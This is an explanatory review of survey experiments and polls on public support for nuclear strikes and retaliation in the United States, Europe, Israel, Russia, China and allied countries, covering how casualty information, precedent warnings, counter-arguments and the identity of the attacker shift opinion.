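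Among those who chose either strike, just over a third wrote mainly that American lives were worth more. Fewer than a fifth wrote mainly about revenge, though nearly half of those who chose to kill 2 million did. This agrees fairly well with Carpenter's finding that only a minority of supporters gave vengeful reasons. Most people who chose the smaller strike, the more common choice, seem to want to save their own side's soldiers and to consider the death toll acceptable, while many who chose the larger one seem to want Iran to suffer.

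People may invent written reasons to defend a choice they made on instinct. The model also sorts answers by vocabulary, so it can group together people who used the same words to make different points. The researchers gave it each person's party, gender and punitiveness score to help it find patterns, so any link between those traits and the reasons is partly built into the model. They did not give it the person's choice, so the sharp differences in the table are more trustworthy.

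People who compared death tolls, or put American lives first, rarely mentioned that a nuclear strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons. They may have considered that danger and dismissed it, but the story didn't mention it, and the options gave only the death tolls.

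## Which facts and arguments lower support

The story used in 2024 left out the danger that other countries would follow America's example, as well as burns, radiation sickness and the law of war. Somebody would bring up all of these in a real debate over a nuclear strike. Several experiments have tested which of them change people's minds, and one has tested whether the change lasts after people hear the other side's reply.

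### Describing what the bomb does

In 2018, the political scientists Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran two survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) summarises the one about the effects of a nuclear blast, which they ran with YouGov. In its scenario, an enemy country was trying to develop nuclear weapons that could someday threaten the United States, and respondents had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the weapons facility.

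One group read nothing about the aftermath. Another read what the weapons would do to the attacked city's buildings and environment, and a third read what they would do to its people. Everyone then answered a preference question and an approval question.

| | No description (percent) | Description of harm to civilians (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the nuclear strike | 22 | 14 |
| Would approve if the president chose it | 67 | 35 |

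Without the description, at least 45 percent of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike that they would not have chosen. The equivalent figures were 11 percent for the larger strike on Mashhad and 17 percent for the smaller nuclear strike on North Korea. The share may be so high here because the only alternative was another air strike on the same facility. Someone who wanted the facility destroyed might have preferred conventional bombs but accepted the president's use of a nuclear one.

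Much of that tolerance disappeared after people read about the victims. Approval of the nuclear strike fell by 32 points. Preference for it fell by only eight, probably in part because so few people preferred it to begin with. Respondents read about the effects of both weapons, so the fall in preference shows that they thought the nuclear one was worse, but the fall in approval could partly reflect disgust at bombing a city with any weapon.

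Some respondents started with false beliefs. One chose the nuclear strike because "I would rather people not suffer than to linger on" after a cruise missile attack. Koch and Wells describe this idea of a quick, painless death as a common misconception. As early as November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. He and other officials feared that public outrage would make the weapon unusable.

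According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), respondents who read about the human harm also felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. The 2015 survey did not show whether supporters of the strike on Mashhad blamed the city's inhabitants before or after choosing the strike. If a description of injuries can reduce blame, then blame depends at least partly on how people feel about the attack and is not just a fixed belief that leads them to support it.

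Many of those who chose the nuclear strike said it was more likely to succeed, and learning about burns gives them no reason to doubt that. Koch and Wells's respondents could also reject the bomb fairly easily, because refusing it did not mean accepting anything like the 20,000 additional American deaths in the Iran scenario. The same description of burns might lower support less in a story where American soldiers were dying.

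### The risk of retaliation

In the other experiment, some respondents learned how likely the enemy was to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Peace Science Digest reports that this also made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, and that respondents were again more willing to back a president's decision than to choose the strike themselves. Koch and Wells, like Haworth, Sagan and Valentino in their North Korea survey, suggest that people rally behind the president in a national crisis. Republicans were more likely than others to support the president's decision. People with military experience were more supportive of conventional strikes and less supportive of nuclear ones.

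In the North Korea survey, putting three American cities at risk of retaliation did not reduce support for a conventional strike. This may be because retaliation seemed unlikely, since the strike had only a one in ten chance of failing. A warning about retaliation probably lowers support only among people who think it could really happen to them.

Koch and Wells conclude that Americans have a tradition of non-use and that "the nuclear taboo, if it exists, is fragile". Their results fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's, since a person who found nuclear use unthinkable would not need a description of the wounds to oppose it. But the group that read nothing is weak evidence against a taboo on choosing nuclear weapons, because 78 percent of its members chose conventional bombs.

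### Death tolls side by side

Approval in the Iran scenario was the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. People respond much more to death tolls when they can compare them, as David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin showed with a conjoint experiment. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans to judge strikes that varied at random in the weapon used, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success, which let them separate the effect of each feature.

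Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that people favoured strikes with fewer civilian casualties, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also affected their preferences when deaths and effectiveness were equal. In the 2024 survey, people found killing 100,000 easier to accept if they had first considered killing 2 million. Such a comparison can therefore lower the number of deaths people will support without making them reject the attack, and an official who wanted a strike could use it to make the strike more acceptable.

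### Arguments that meet a reply

In all these experiments, respondents read facts that might lower their support for nuclear use, but no counter-arguments. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino 2025) gave Americans messages against US nuclear use in a conflict, paired with messages in favour of it. The messages dealt with the legality of nuclear use, the military effectiveness of the weapons, and the chance that American use would set a precedent for others.

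Sagan and Valentino argue that a message must meet three conditions to reduce support. It must be novel, offering information or an interpretation that people have probably not already considered. It must be salient, connecting with what they care about. And it must be resilient, keeping its effect when they also hear a strong argument for the other side.

An argument is resilient if its effect lasts after people read a reply to it. Suppose 50 percent of people support a strike when they have read no arguments, and 40 percent do after reading a warning against it. If 49 percent support it after reading both the warning and a reply, the reply almost wiped out the warning's effect. If 41 percent do, the warning is resilient. An experiment that stopped after the warning would find the same ten-point drop in both cases.

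Sagan and Valentino call the effects of most of the real messages "modest and reversible". The exception, which reduced support the most, was the warning that using nuclear weapons might make America's adversaries more likely to use them in future. Valentino told Stanford in an interview that this message "stuck" when people also read counterarguments, while the effects of most others were "largely washed out". CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, which includes the interview, also reports that legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects than this warning.

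The weak effect of messages about military effectiveness is a little surprising, because the odds of success mattered so much in *Atomic Aversion*. But the scenario in that study stated the odds as fact, and respondents had no reason to doubt them. In a debate, one side claims that conventional bombs would be enough and the other side denies it. People who can't tell who is right may keep the view they started with.

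### Why the warning about precedent works

The precedent argument was already opponents' main worry in 2013, but supporters of a strike hardly mentioned it in 2024. The 2025 result suggests that many supporters had never considered it, because a reminder should not have changed many minds if they had already considered and dismissed it.

People learn less from a message about the law. Most of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents already knew that the law forbids attacks on civilians, and in a later UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent said that another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Many people who support a strike in these experiments must already believe that the law forbids such attacks or that it should.

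The warning about precedent is also about American safety. The most common reason for choosing a strike in 2024 was that American lives are worth more than foreign ones. People who believe this can accept the warning without changing their values, as long as they are persuaded that the strike would put more Americans in danger later. To accept an appeal to the rights of Iranian civilians, they would have to care about people they have just decided to sacrifice.

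It is harder to explain why the warning still lowers support after respondents hear a reply. One possible reason is that a supporter of the strike can answer a moral objection by pointing to the soldiers it would save, which most respondents already want, but can't easily reassure people about what Russia or North Korea might do in twenty years. That uncertainty also weakens the warning itself, because nobody knows how much an American strike would change other countries' behaviour, and governments have their own reasons for using or not using nuclear weapons. The warning is a plausible forecast, but its persuasiveness doesn't make it true. Tannenwald's history supports it to the extent that each year without nuclear use has made the next use harder to justify.

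It also does little to protect the people in the target city, who could still die in conventional bombing. Strengthening noncombatant immunity, and not only nuclear restraint, requires a different argument. Moral and legal arguments are the obvious candidates.

### Did reminders of the law work or not?

Carpenter and Montgomery found that asking people a single question about the ethics of attacking civilians cut support for bombing the city by 11 points. Carpenter still argues, on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, that people become less willing to support nuclear use and indiscriminate attacks when researchers tell them about international law or remind them of the weapons' inhumane effects. That seems to conflict with the small effects that legal and moral messages had in 2025.

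Part of the explanation is that the earlier experiment included no counterarguments. Its 11-point drop is like the first drop in the invented example, before the reply. But this can't be the full explanation if, as Valentino's account implies, most of the 2025 messages had limited effects even before counterarguments erased those effects.

The wording may matter more. Carpenter and Montgomery asked people whether it is wrong to attack civilians, and most agreed, so they would have to contradict themselves to then choose the bombing. People who read someone else's argument that a strike is illegal can dismiss it without contradicting themselves. If this is right, getting people to state a principle lowers support more than telling them about it, even when they already hold the principle.

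The scenarios also raised different legal issues. Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents considered a conventional attack designed to kill civilians, which is plainly illegal. The law on nuclear weapons is less settled, so a message that a nuclear strike is illegal should be easier to rebut.

These explanations are compatible, and researchers can't tell from the existing results how much each contributes. They could find out by giving everyone the same story, asking some people about the law and telling others about it, and then giving half of each group a reply.

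A legal argument might also be more persuasive if it emphasized the consequences of breaking the rule. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, researchers say that states face real consequences for acts others see as illegitimate. One of them, Colleen Larkin, says recent studies have examined the trade-offs people make without necessarily identifying how moral rules and self-interest interact. The precedent warning appeals to both, because the future danger to Americans comes from weakening a rule that now protects them.

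### A real crisis

A government that wanted to use nuclear weapons would make moral and legal arguments of its own. President Truman's announcement of the first atomic attack described Hiroshima as "a military base" and appealed to ethics and law, as Dill and Sagan note in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on nuclear law and ethics. Fifty-nine scientists from the bomb project had petitioned Truman not to use the bomb against Japan, but because it was still secret, the public heard his case before theirs.

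The 2025 experiment suggests that if people hear both sides, most of the arguments will roughly cancel out, and that opponents would do best to talk about precedent. This assumes that people hear both sides equally. In practice, a president gets far more attention than an arms control group, and many voters would follow their own party's leaders. CISAC lists the influence of such leaders among the questions the experiment left open. A warning could also remain persuasive after an immediate counterargument but lose its effect over weeks of war news.

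These experiments have not tested vivid descriptions in the same way. Advocates of a strike could answer them with equally vivid accounts of wounded American soldiers, and the two might cancel out. But photographs and survivors' accounts of a strike would keep arriving long after the president's speech. Koch and Wells's approval figures suggest that a president who relied on a poll showing 67 percent approval might find barely half that support once people had seen the effects of the strike.

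Opinion can also shift before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. UMass Amherst surveyed Americans from June 9 to 23, 2025, while Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. During the survey, support for leaving nuclear decisions to the president alone fell by ten points among people with military training. Different people answered at each stage of the crisis, so some of the fall could reflect differences between those groups.

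## What publics outside the United States say: surveys since 2022

Most experiments on nuclear attitudes have used American participants. Surveys since 2022 give only limited support to some scholars' suspicion that Americans were unusually hawkish and that other Western publics had more fully absorbed the norms against nuclear use and against killing civilians. Comparing countries is also hard because researchers have asked different publics about very different strikes.

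### Four democracies and a laboratory in Libya

*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) presented the same dilemma to Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis. All four countries have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never officially acknowledged its arsenal.

Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, describe the mock news article that respondents read. In it, a terrorist group in Libya is preparing a chemical attack on Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on the respondent's country. The government can bomb the group's laboratory with conventional weapons, which have a 45 percent chance of destroying it, or with nuclear weapons, which have a 90 percent chance. Either strike would cause 2,700 casualties, while the terrorist attack would claim an estimated 3,000 victims.

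If all these casualties are deaths, and the terrorists are certain to attack unless their laboratory is destroyed, the nuclear strike saves 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700 lives on average and kills the same number of people. The conventional strike also kills 2,700 but saves only 1,350. On these numbers alone, the nuclear strike is the better choice for anyone who values their compatriots' lives at all. Respondents who still chose conventional weapons must have cared about something else, such as precedent, fallout or the wrongness of using a nuclear weapon.

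In each of the four countries surveyed, the United States, Britain, France and Israel, a majority or near majority was willing to support nuclear use when it was more effective than the conventional option. Because a near majority can be less than half, the study doesn't establish that most people in all four countries would back the strike. Israelis were the most hawkish, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. Americans fell between them, about level with the French, so they were not outliers.

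Dill and colleagues conclude that absolute prohibitions have little effect on opinion in any of the four countries, and that people mostly reason from consequences. Support fell as the number of incidental civilian deaths rose. People's retributiveness and their preference for compatriots over foreign civilians also helped to explain their answers.

A person who accepts 2,700 incidental deaths but rejects a much higher number may be applying the proportionality rule, so the fall in support is not in itself evidence against a belief in noncombatant immunity. The answers about deliberately targeting civilians are stronger evidence against it. The French were as willing as Americans to target civilians deliberately, and Israelis were more willing.

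The ranking doesn't necessarily reflect different moral beliefs, either. A chemical attack on Tel Aviv may have seemed much more likely to Israelis than one on London did to Britons, which would have made the same story more frightening. There is some evidence that fear matters. In survey experiments in Israel and the United States, Doreen Horschig (2021) found that reminding Israelis of death raised their support for a pre-emptive nuclear strike (*Israel and the Nuclear Norm*). It is still unclear how much of the gap between Israel and Britain comes from fear.

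### The dispute over the four-country survey

Pelopidas and Egeland (2023), in *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons*, point out that other polls found fairly strong opposition to nuclear use in Britain, France and the United States. They argue that different survey methods measure different layers of opinion, each real in its own way, and that the right one to study depends on the research question.

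Ordinary polls elsewhere in Europe also find strong opposition to using nuclear weapons. In March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 85 percent of Central and Eastern Europeans said that no situation would morally justify using them, according to Horschig. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent chose the statement that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong, while 10 percent chose the statement that they are merely more powerful and that their use may sometimes be appropriate.

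Those Italian figures depend on a forced choice, much as the American majorities for bombing Mashhad did. Each statement combines two ideas, so someone who thinks that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different, but would use them after a nuclear attack on Rome, has no suitable answer. Some of the 81 percent may have held this view and picked the closer statement.

Battistelli and Farruggia try to settle the dispute by distinguishing opinions, which are detached and relatively rational, from attitudes, which are more emotional. They think standard polls measure opinions, while experiments with urgent stories measure attitudes. This explains why the same person might reject nuclear use in general and support it in a crisis. But the labels seem too neat, because a respondent who compares the odds of two strikes and the deaths each would cause is reasoning at least as much as one who agrees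 that nuclear use is always wrong. Support in the four countries also fell as civilian deaths rose, which suggests that people were paying attention to the details.

The critics' objection to the story's emphasis is stronger. Its headline read "Joint Chiefs Say Nuclear Airstrike Doubles Chances" of destroying the laboratory, so readers saw the main argument for the strike, backed by the military's authority, before they learned anything about the costs. In their reply, *Public Opinion and the Nuclear Taboo Across Nations*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) rejected the complaint that respondents were too emotionally invested and suggested that they might not be invested enough, much as Sagan and Valentino had argued about the Iran scenario. This is a fair point about emotion, but it doesn't answer the concern about the headline.

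Both kinds of survey are useful if readers don't confuse their purposes. A government deciding in peacetime whether to promise never to use nuclear weapons first would mostly encounter the general objection, but if it faced a chemical attack on its capital, public opinion would probably be closer to the answers about Libya. Like Carpenter, Pelopidas and Egeland are also concerned about how scholars should publicise such findings.

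In the Italian survey, Battistelli and Farruggia identified a group of "reactive" respondents, who favoured harsh punishment and were ready to take justice into their own hands. These people were more likely to think that nuclear use could be appropriate. So were right-wing Italians, but political orientation stopped being statistically significant once the researchers took reactivity into account. Slovic and colleagues found something similar for punitiveness and party in the United States. But younger Italians were more open to nuclear use than older ones, whereas Americans over 60 had been the most willing to bomb Mashhad.

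### Russia before and after the invasion of Ukraine

In *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), the political scientists Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about nuclear attacks in a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltic states. Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one, as Joshua Schwartz reports in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024).

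This is evidence of an aversion to nuclear weapons, but not necessarily a moral one. NATO includes three nuclear powers, and a Russian might oppose a nuclear attack on it simply to avoid being killed in retaliation. For this reason, Schwartz considers the scenario a relatively easy test of the norm. The same objection applies to an earlier study by Lauren Sukin, in which majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea.

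After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian threats raised fears that the public would become more comfortable with nuclear war. Smetana and Onderco tested this with another preregistered survey experiment on a representative sample of Russians. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had remained stable.

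Constant threats apparently did not make nuclear use seem more normal, which is somewhat reassuring. But a stable average can hide opposite shifts in opinion, as it seems to have done in the American survey about North Korea. The target also matters. Many of the fears since 2022 have concerned a Russian strike on Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russians who oppose attacking NATO because they fear retaliation might feel differently about attacking Ukraine.

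### Can people answer freely under authoritarian rule?

Russians may worry about who will see their answers to a survey about war, because Russian law has punished people for "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022. Cautious respondents might approve of whatever the Russian army does in the survey's scenario, which would make support for both kinds of attack look higher than it is. If so, the disapproval of nuclear use that Smetana and Onderco found is more believable, because people expressed it despite pressure to approve. But respondents could also have overstated their disapproval if they thought the government wanted the public to see nuclear weapons as a last resort.

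Random assignment helps with part of this problem. If fear raises approval of the nuclear and conventional attacks by the same amount, the difference between them is still accurate, even though both approval levels are too high. But fear might not affect them equally, because after 2022 criticising a conventional attack could feel like criticising the actual war in Ukraine, while criticising an imaginary nuclear attack might feel safer. The difference would then exaggerate Russians' aversion to nuclear weapons.

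Fear also complicates comparisons over time. If Russians became more afraid to voice disapproval after the invasion, real support for nuclear use might have fallen while the survey results stayed the same.

Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether people are hiding their views. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as approval of a nuclear strike. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks about the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 20 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers then compare this figure with the answers to a direct question to estimate how many people are hiding their views. The method needs large samples because its estimates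 are much less precise than those from a direct question.

In China, official policy creates a different bias. The government has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so opposing nuclear use is the loyal answer to a general question. Horschig writes that Chinese citizens strongly oppose nuclear use under any circumstances, but an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists China among the countries where a majority or near majority would support their own government's nuclear use under some conditions.

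The two accounts of Chinese opinion could both be right if one reflects a general question and the other a particular scenario. Americans also reject first use in principle but support it in some scenarios. Loyalty to China's official promise not to use nuclear weapons first might explain why Chinese respondents oppose nuclear use in general, but it's harder to see why it would lead them to support a strike in a scenario. Because the accounts differ so much, the evidence is too thin to say whether the Chinese public supports nuclear strikes more or less than any other.

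### When an ally uses the bomb

People may judge a nuclear strike differently depending on who carries it out. American officials have long assumed that even friendly countries would be appalled if the United States used nuclear weapons. In 1950, NSC 68, a secret report that shaped American Cold War policy, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people abroad would doubt it was just. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, warned that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies".

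To test this assumption, Schwartz ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in India. He adapted the designs of *Atomic Aversion* and the Iran scenario, but varied which country launched the nuclear attack. The attacker was the respondent's own country, an ally or partner, or a country that was neither, depending on the group. An ally has a formal defence pact with the respondent's country, as France does with the United States, while a partner, such as Israel, has a close strategic relationship but no such pact.

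People supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government, and considered it about as moral. They were less supportive of a nuclear strike by any other country, although support was quite high in every case. Conventional strikes produced the same pattern, so the lower support for strikes by other countries reflects distrust of their use of force in general rather than a specific objection to their nuclear weapons.

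Schwartz explains the results with the theory of virtuous violence, which Slovic and colleagues also use, and adds that people count friendly countries as part of the group they want to protect. Before collecting the data, he had registered the opposite prediction, that people would judge an ally's strike more harshly than their own country's, so he is less likely to have interpreted ambiguous results to suit his theory.

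However, he reports that the differences between allies and the home country were not statistically significant, which does not show that they were zero. An experiment with 500 people in each group, for instance, would often fail to detect a true difference of three or four points. The results do count against a large difference of the kind Dulles expected.

These findings are less of a challenge to the history of the Korean War. Much of the foreign opinion that worried Washington in 1950 came from Asia, including countries that were not American allies. People there would have judged an American bomb as the act of an outsider, and Schwartz's results suggest they would have been less forgiving. Disapproval in such countries can still matter to leaders. Debak Das, whose interviews Schwartz cites, found that Indian policymakers were highly concerned about international reactions during the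 Kargil War with Pakistan, the first direct war between two nuclear-armed states.

Survey support among an allied public is also weak evidence of what its government would do after a real attack. People might approve of a strike on a common enemy and still want their own country to stay out of the war that followed.

### Comparing the surveys

The main results look like this when set out together.

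| Public and study | Date | Target and deaths | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (Sagan and Valentino) | 2015 | City of Mashhad, 100,000 civilians | Preference for a nuclear strike over a ground war | 56 percent |
| Americans, Britons, French and Israelis (Dill and colleagues) | Published 2022 | Laboratory in Libya, 2,700 casualties in the basic version | Support for a more effective nuclear strike | Majority or near majority; Israelis most hawkish, Britons least |
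| Central and Eastern Europeans (Horschig) | March 2022 | None named | Whether any situation would morally justify nuclear use | 85 percent said none would |
| Russians (Smetana and Onderco) | Published 2023 | NATO, in a war in the Baltics | Approval of nuclear and conventional attacks | More disapproval of the nuclear attack |
| Russians (Smetana and Onderco) | After the 2022 invasion | NATO countries | Support for nuclear use | Stable |
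| Americans and Indians (Schwartz) | Published 2024 | Adapted from the American experiments | Approval and perceived morality | No significant difference between an ally's strike and their own country's |
| Italians (Battistelli and Farruggia) | January 2025 | None named | Choice between two general statements | 81 percent said nuclear use is always wrong |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of countries because the surveys asked different kinds of questions. In the American survey, 56 percent chose to destroy Mashhad, while 81 percent of Italians called nuclear use always wrong. Much of the apparent gap probably comes from asking the Americans about a war and the Italians about a principle. When the Chicago Council asked Americans a general question in 2010, 77 percent opposed first use, which is close to the Italian figure, although the wording was different.

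The scenarios also differ in what respondents are asked to accept. The civilians in Mashhad were the target, while those in Libya would die because they were near the target. Nuclear retaliation is a concern for a Russian who imagines attacking NATO, but not for an American who imagines attacking Iran. Only the survey by Dill and colleagues compares levels of support across several countries using the same scenario, so its ranking is the only reasonably sound one in the table. Even that ranking assumes that a terrorist threat from Libya means much the same to people in London as to people in Tel Aviv.

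### Nuclear weapons or the harm they do

Most of these surveys compare nuclear weapons with conventional ones or ask about nuclear weapons alone. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) compared six kinds of weapon in a 2023 experiment on Americans to separate objections to the weapon from objections to the deaths it causes.

In the survey's scenario, Japan is in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. The United States could help by attacking a Chinese or Russian factory that makes weapons for warships. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated their approval of every strike from 1 to 5, and chose one from each pair. Each strike used a nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber weapon. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area. A strike had a 65 or 95 percent chance of success and would kill "some",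 "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons and cluster munitions. Chemical and biological weapons were much less popular, and nuclear weapons were the least popular. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike.

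Readers can use the regression results from Allison and colleagues to calculate the predicted approval for each combination of weapon and death toll. These are the predicted ratings for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success.

| Weapon | "Some" deaths | "Many" deaths | "A massive amount of" deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
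| Cluster | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Respondents rate a nuclear strike that kills "some" people lower than a conventional strike that kills "a massive amount". Averaged over all the strikes, using nuclear instead of conventional weapons lowers approval by 0.91 points, while going from the lowest death toll to the highest lowers it by 0.57. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent increases approval by only 0.18.

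The approval ratings suggest that the weapon influenced support more than the death toll did, although Allison and colleagues describe the death toll as the strongest influence. Respondents' own accounts fit that description, as 71 percent called the number of casualties very important to their choices and 58 percent said the same of the weapon. They may not have realised how strongly they were reacting to the word "nuclear", or may have preferred to say that they cared about lives. The comparison also depends on which death tolls the experiment used, because a wider range could have had a larger effect.

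The results conflict with the experiment on Mashhad, where about three-quarters of the opposition to a nuclear attack would have remained if the bombs had been conventional. The death tolls may explain part of the conflict. In the East China Sea scenario, nuclear weapons lower approval by 1.1 points when the strike kills "some" people, but by only 0.7 when it kills "a massive amount". The Mashhad attack killed at least 100,000 people whatever the weapon, and using nuclear weapons may reduce approval less when so many people die. Another possible explanation is that China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Iran in the 2015 story could not.

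Allison and colleagues consider retaliation a secondary concern. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after either a conventional or a chemical strike, even though they disapproved of chemical weapons far more. Respondents also thought a biological attack slightly more likely than a nuclear one to lead to escalation. But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. Someone could expect China to respond to both a conventional and a nuclear strike, yet oppose only the nuclear one for fear of a nuclear response.

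The vagueness of "some" and "many" is a harder problem. The researchers avoided exact figures because precise predictions are rare in war and large numbers can numb people. But a respondent may picture a few dozen deaths when a conventional strike kills "some" people and several thousand when a nuclear strike does. If so, part of the apparent objection to nuclear weapons would be an objection to the higher death toll that people imagine. The Iran scenario gave the same number of deaths for both weapons, so it better separates these objections, although respondents could still have assumed that radiation would kill more people later.

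Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. If a small change in context can reverse how people rank weapons, their ranking probably doesn't come from a fixed belief that nuclear weapons are uniquely evil.

Italians who opposed nuclear use also objected mainly to the harm it would do. Battistelli and Farruggia asked those who had called it always wrong to explain why. Fifty-one percent cited the serious and lasting harm to innocent civilians, and 8 percent cited the environment. Another 15 percent feared retaliation, and 8 percent worried about setting a precedent. Only 12 percent said that nuclear weapons were inherently immoral, and 6 percent said that they were illegal. Together, these last two groups made up about 15 percent of all the Italians surveyed.

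Just over half of the Italians who said "always" gave a reason that might not apply to a small nuclear strike on warships far out at sea.

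## Whether voters want nuclear retaliation and whether leaders listen

Most experiments so far concern first use, so majority support for bombing Mashhad doesn't show that Americans would demand nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack.

In principle, far more people accept retaliation than first use. In a YouGov survey of Americans in autumn 2025, 56 percent said their country should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while 7 percent said it should sometimes use them without having suffered one. Another 21 percent said it should never use them.

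Carrying out retaliation could still be harder to justify than the strike on Mashhad, which was supposed to save 20,000 soldiers. A retaliatory strike can't save the people the enemy has already killed, and an enemy with nuclear weapons left may use them in reply. Retaliation might destroy some of those weapons, discourage a second attack or satisfy a wish for revenge, but pollsters rarely ask respondents which of these they want.

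### Polls about a nuclear response

American polls on retaliation give very different answers depending on who suffers the attack and what else the country could do about it.

| Attack | Poll | Nuclear response (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, on the United States | Chicago Council, March 2022 | 72 |
| Chemical or biological, on the United States | Chicago Council, March 2022 | 54 |
| Nuclear, on a NATO ally | Chicago Council, March 2022 | 44 |
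| Chemical or biological, on a NATO ally | Chicago Council, March 2022 | 31 |
| Nuclear, on the United States | YouGov, March 2024 | 62 |
| Nuclear, on an American city | YouGov, February 2024 | 38 |
| Nuclear, on an American military target | YouGov, February 2024 | 27 |
| Nuclear, on a city in Taiwan | YouGov, February 2024 | 14 |
| Nuclear, on a city in Ukraine | YouGov, February 2024 | 13 |

When asked whether they would support a nuclear response, 72 percent of people said they would in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, as did 62 percent in a March 2024 YouGov poll, where only 19 percent were opposed. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked a different sample to pick the best response to a nuclear attack on an American city from a list. In that poll, 38 percent chose nuclear retaliation and 27 percent chose declaring war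 without using nuclear weapons.

The same firm found a majority for nuclear retaliation in one poll and a minority in the other. This resembles the difference between approval and preference in the Iran scenario and probably has the same cause. Many people would accept a nuclear response but would prefer a conventional one if given the choice. A president who retaliated with nuclear weapons could expect a lot of support, but these polls don't suggest that most voters would insist on a nuclear response.

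Support for nuclear retaliation was 11 points higher when the attack hit an American city instead of a military target. For attacks in Ukraine and Taiwan, the difference was only two or three points. Respondents weren't told what the United States would hit in return, so those who wanted to retaliate for an attack on a city could have been thinking of missile silos, a capital or no particular target.

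An experiment by Sukin and Seitz separates anger at a nuclear attack from anger at the killing of civilians, which ordinary polls don't distinguish. They describe attacks on the United States that vary in the weapon and the target (a conventional military base, a nuclear facility or a civilian site), then ask whether respondents want to concede or retaliate, and how intensely.

### Retaliation on behalf of an ally

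The United States has promised to defend dozens of allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. It requires the American public to accept more risk than ordinary deterrence does, because retaliating for an attack on Seoul or Warsaw could lead to an attack on Chicago.

*Under the Umbrella* (Allison, Herzog and Ko 2022) tested support for the US promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, surveying 6,623 people in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Respondents read realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. The researchers chose this case because nuclear retaliation seemed most likely there. Support for a nuclear response was low in all three countries. It was higher when North Korea had used nuclear weapons first, but still limited.

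The deaths of American soldiers stationed in the allied country did not increase Americans' demands for nuclear retaliation. This is surprising because such troops are supposed to act as a "tripwire" that would force the United States to respond, since an enemy can't attack the ally without killing Americans. People might still want a conventional war over these deaths, so the experiment doesn't show that the public would be indifferent to them. In the 2019 survey on North Korea, the deaths of 46 American sailors were enough for a majority to support a massive conventional strike.

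Respondents to the Chicago Council's polls were also reluctant to use nuclear weapons to defend allies, even though the pollsters had just reminded them of the American commitment to NATO. In a second poll, from the spring of 2022, respondents considered a Russian attack on an ally such as Poland or Germany. Fifteen percent would use nuclear weapons against Russia unconditionally, 23 percent only if Russia used them first, 27 percent only to defend the United States itself, and 33 percent never.

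Support is even lower where no alliance exists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023) reports strong reluctance to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Few respondents knew much about nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that a large nuclear war might cause, so most had other reasons for holding back.

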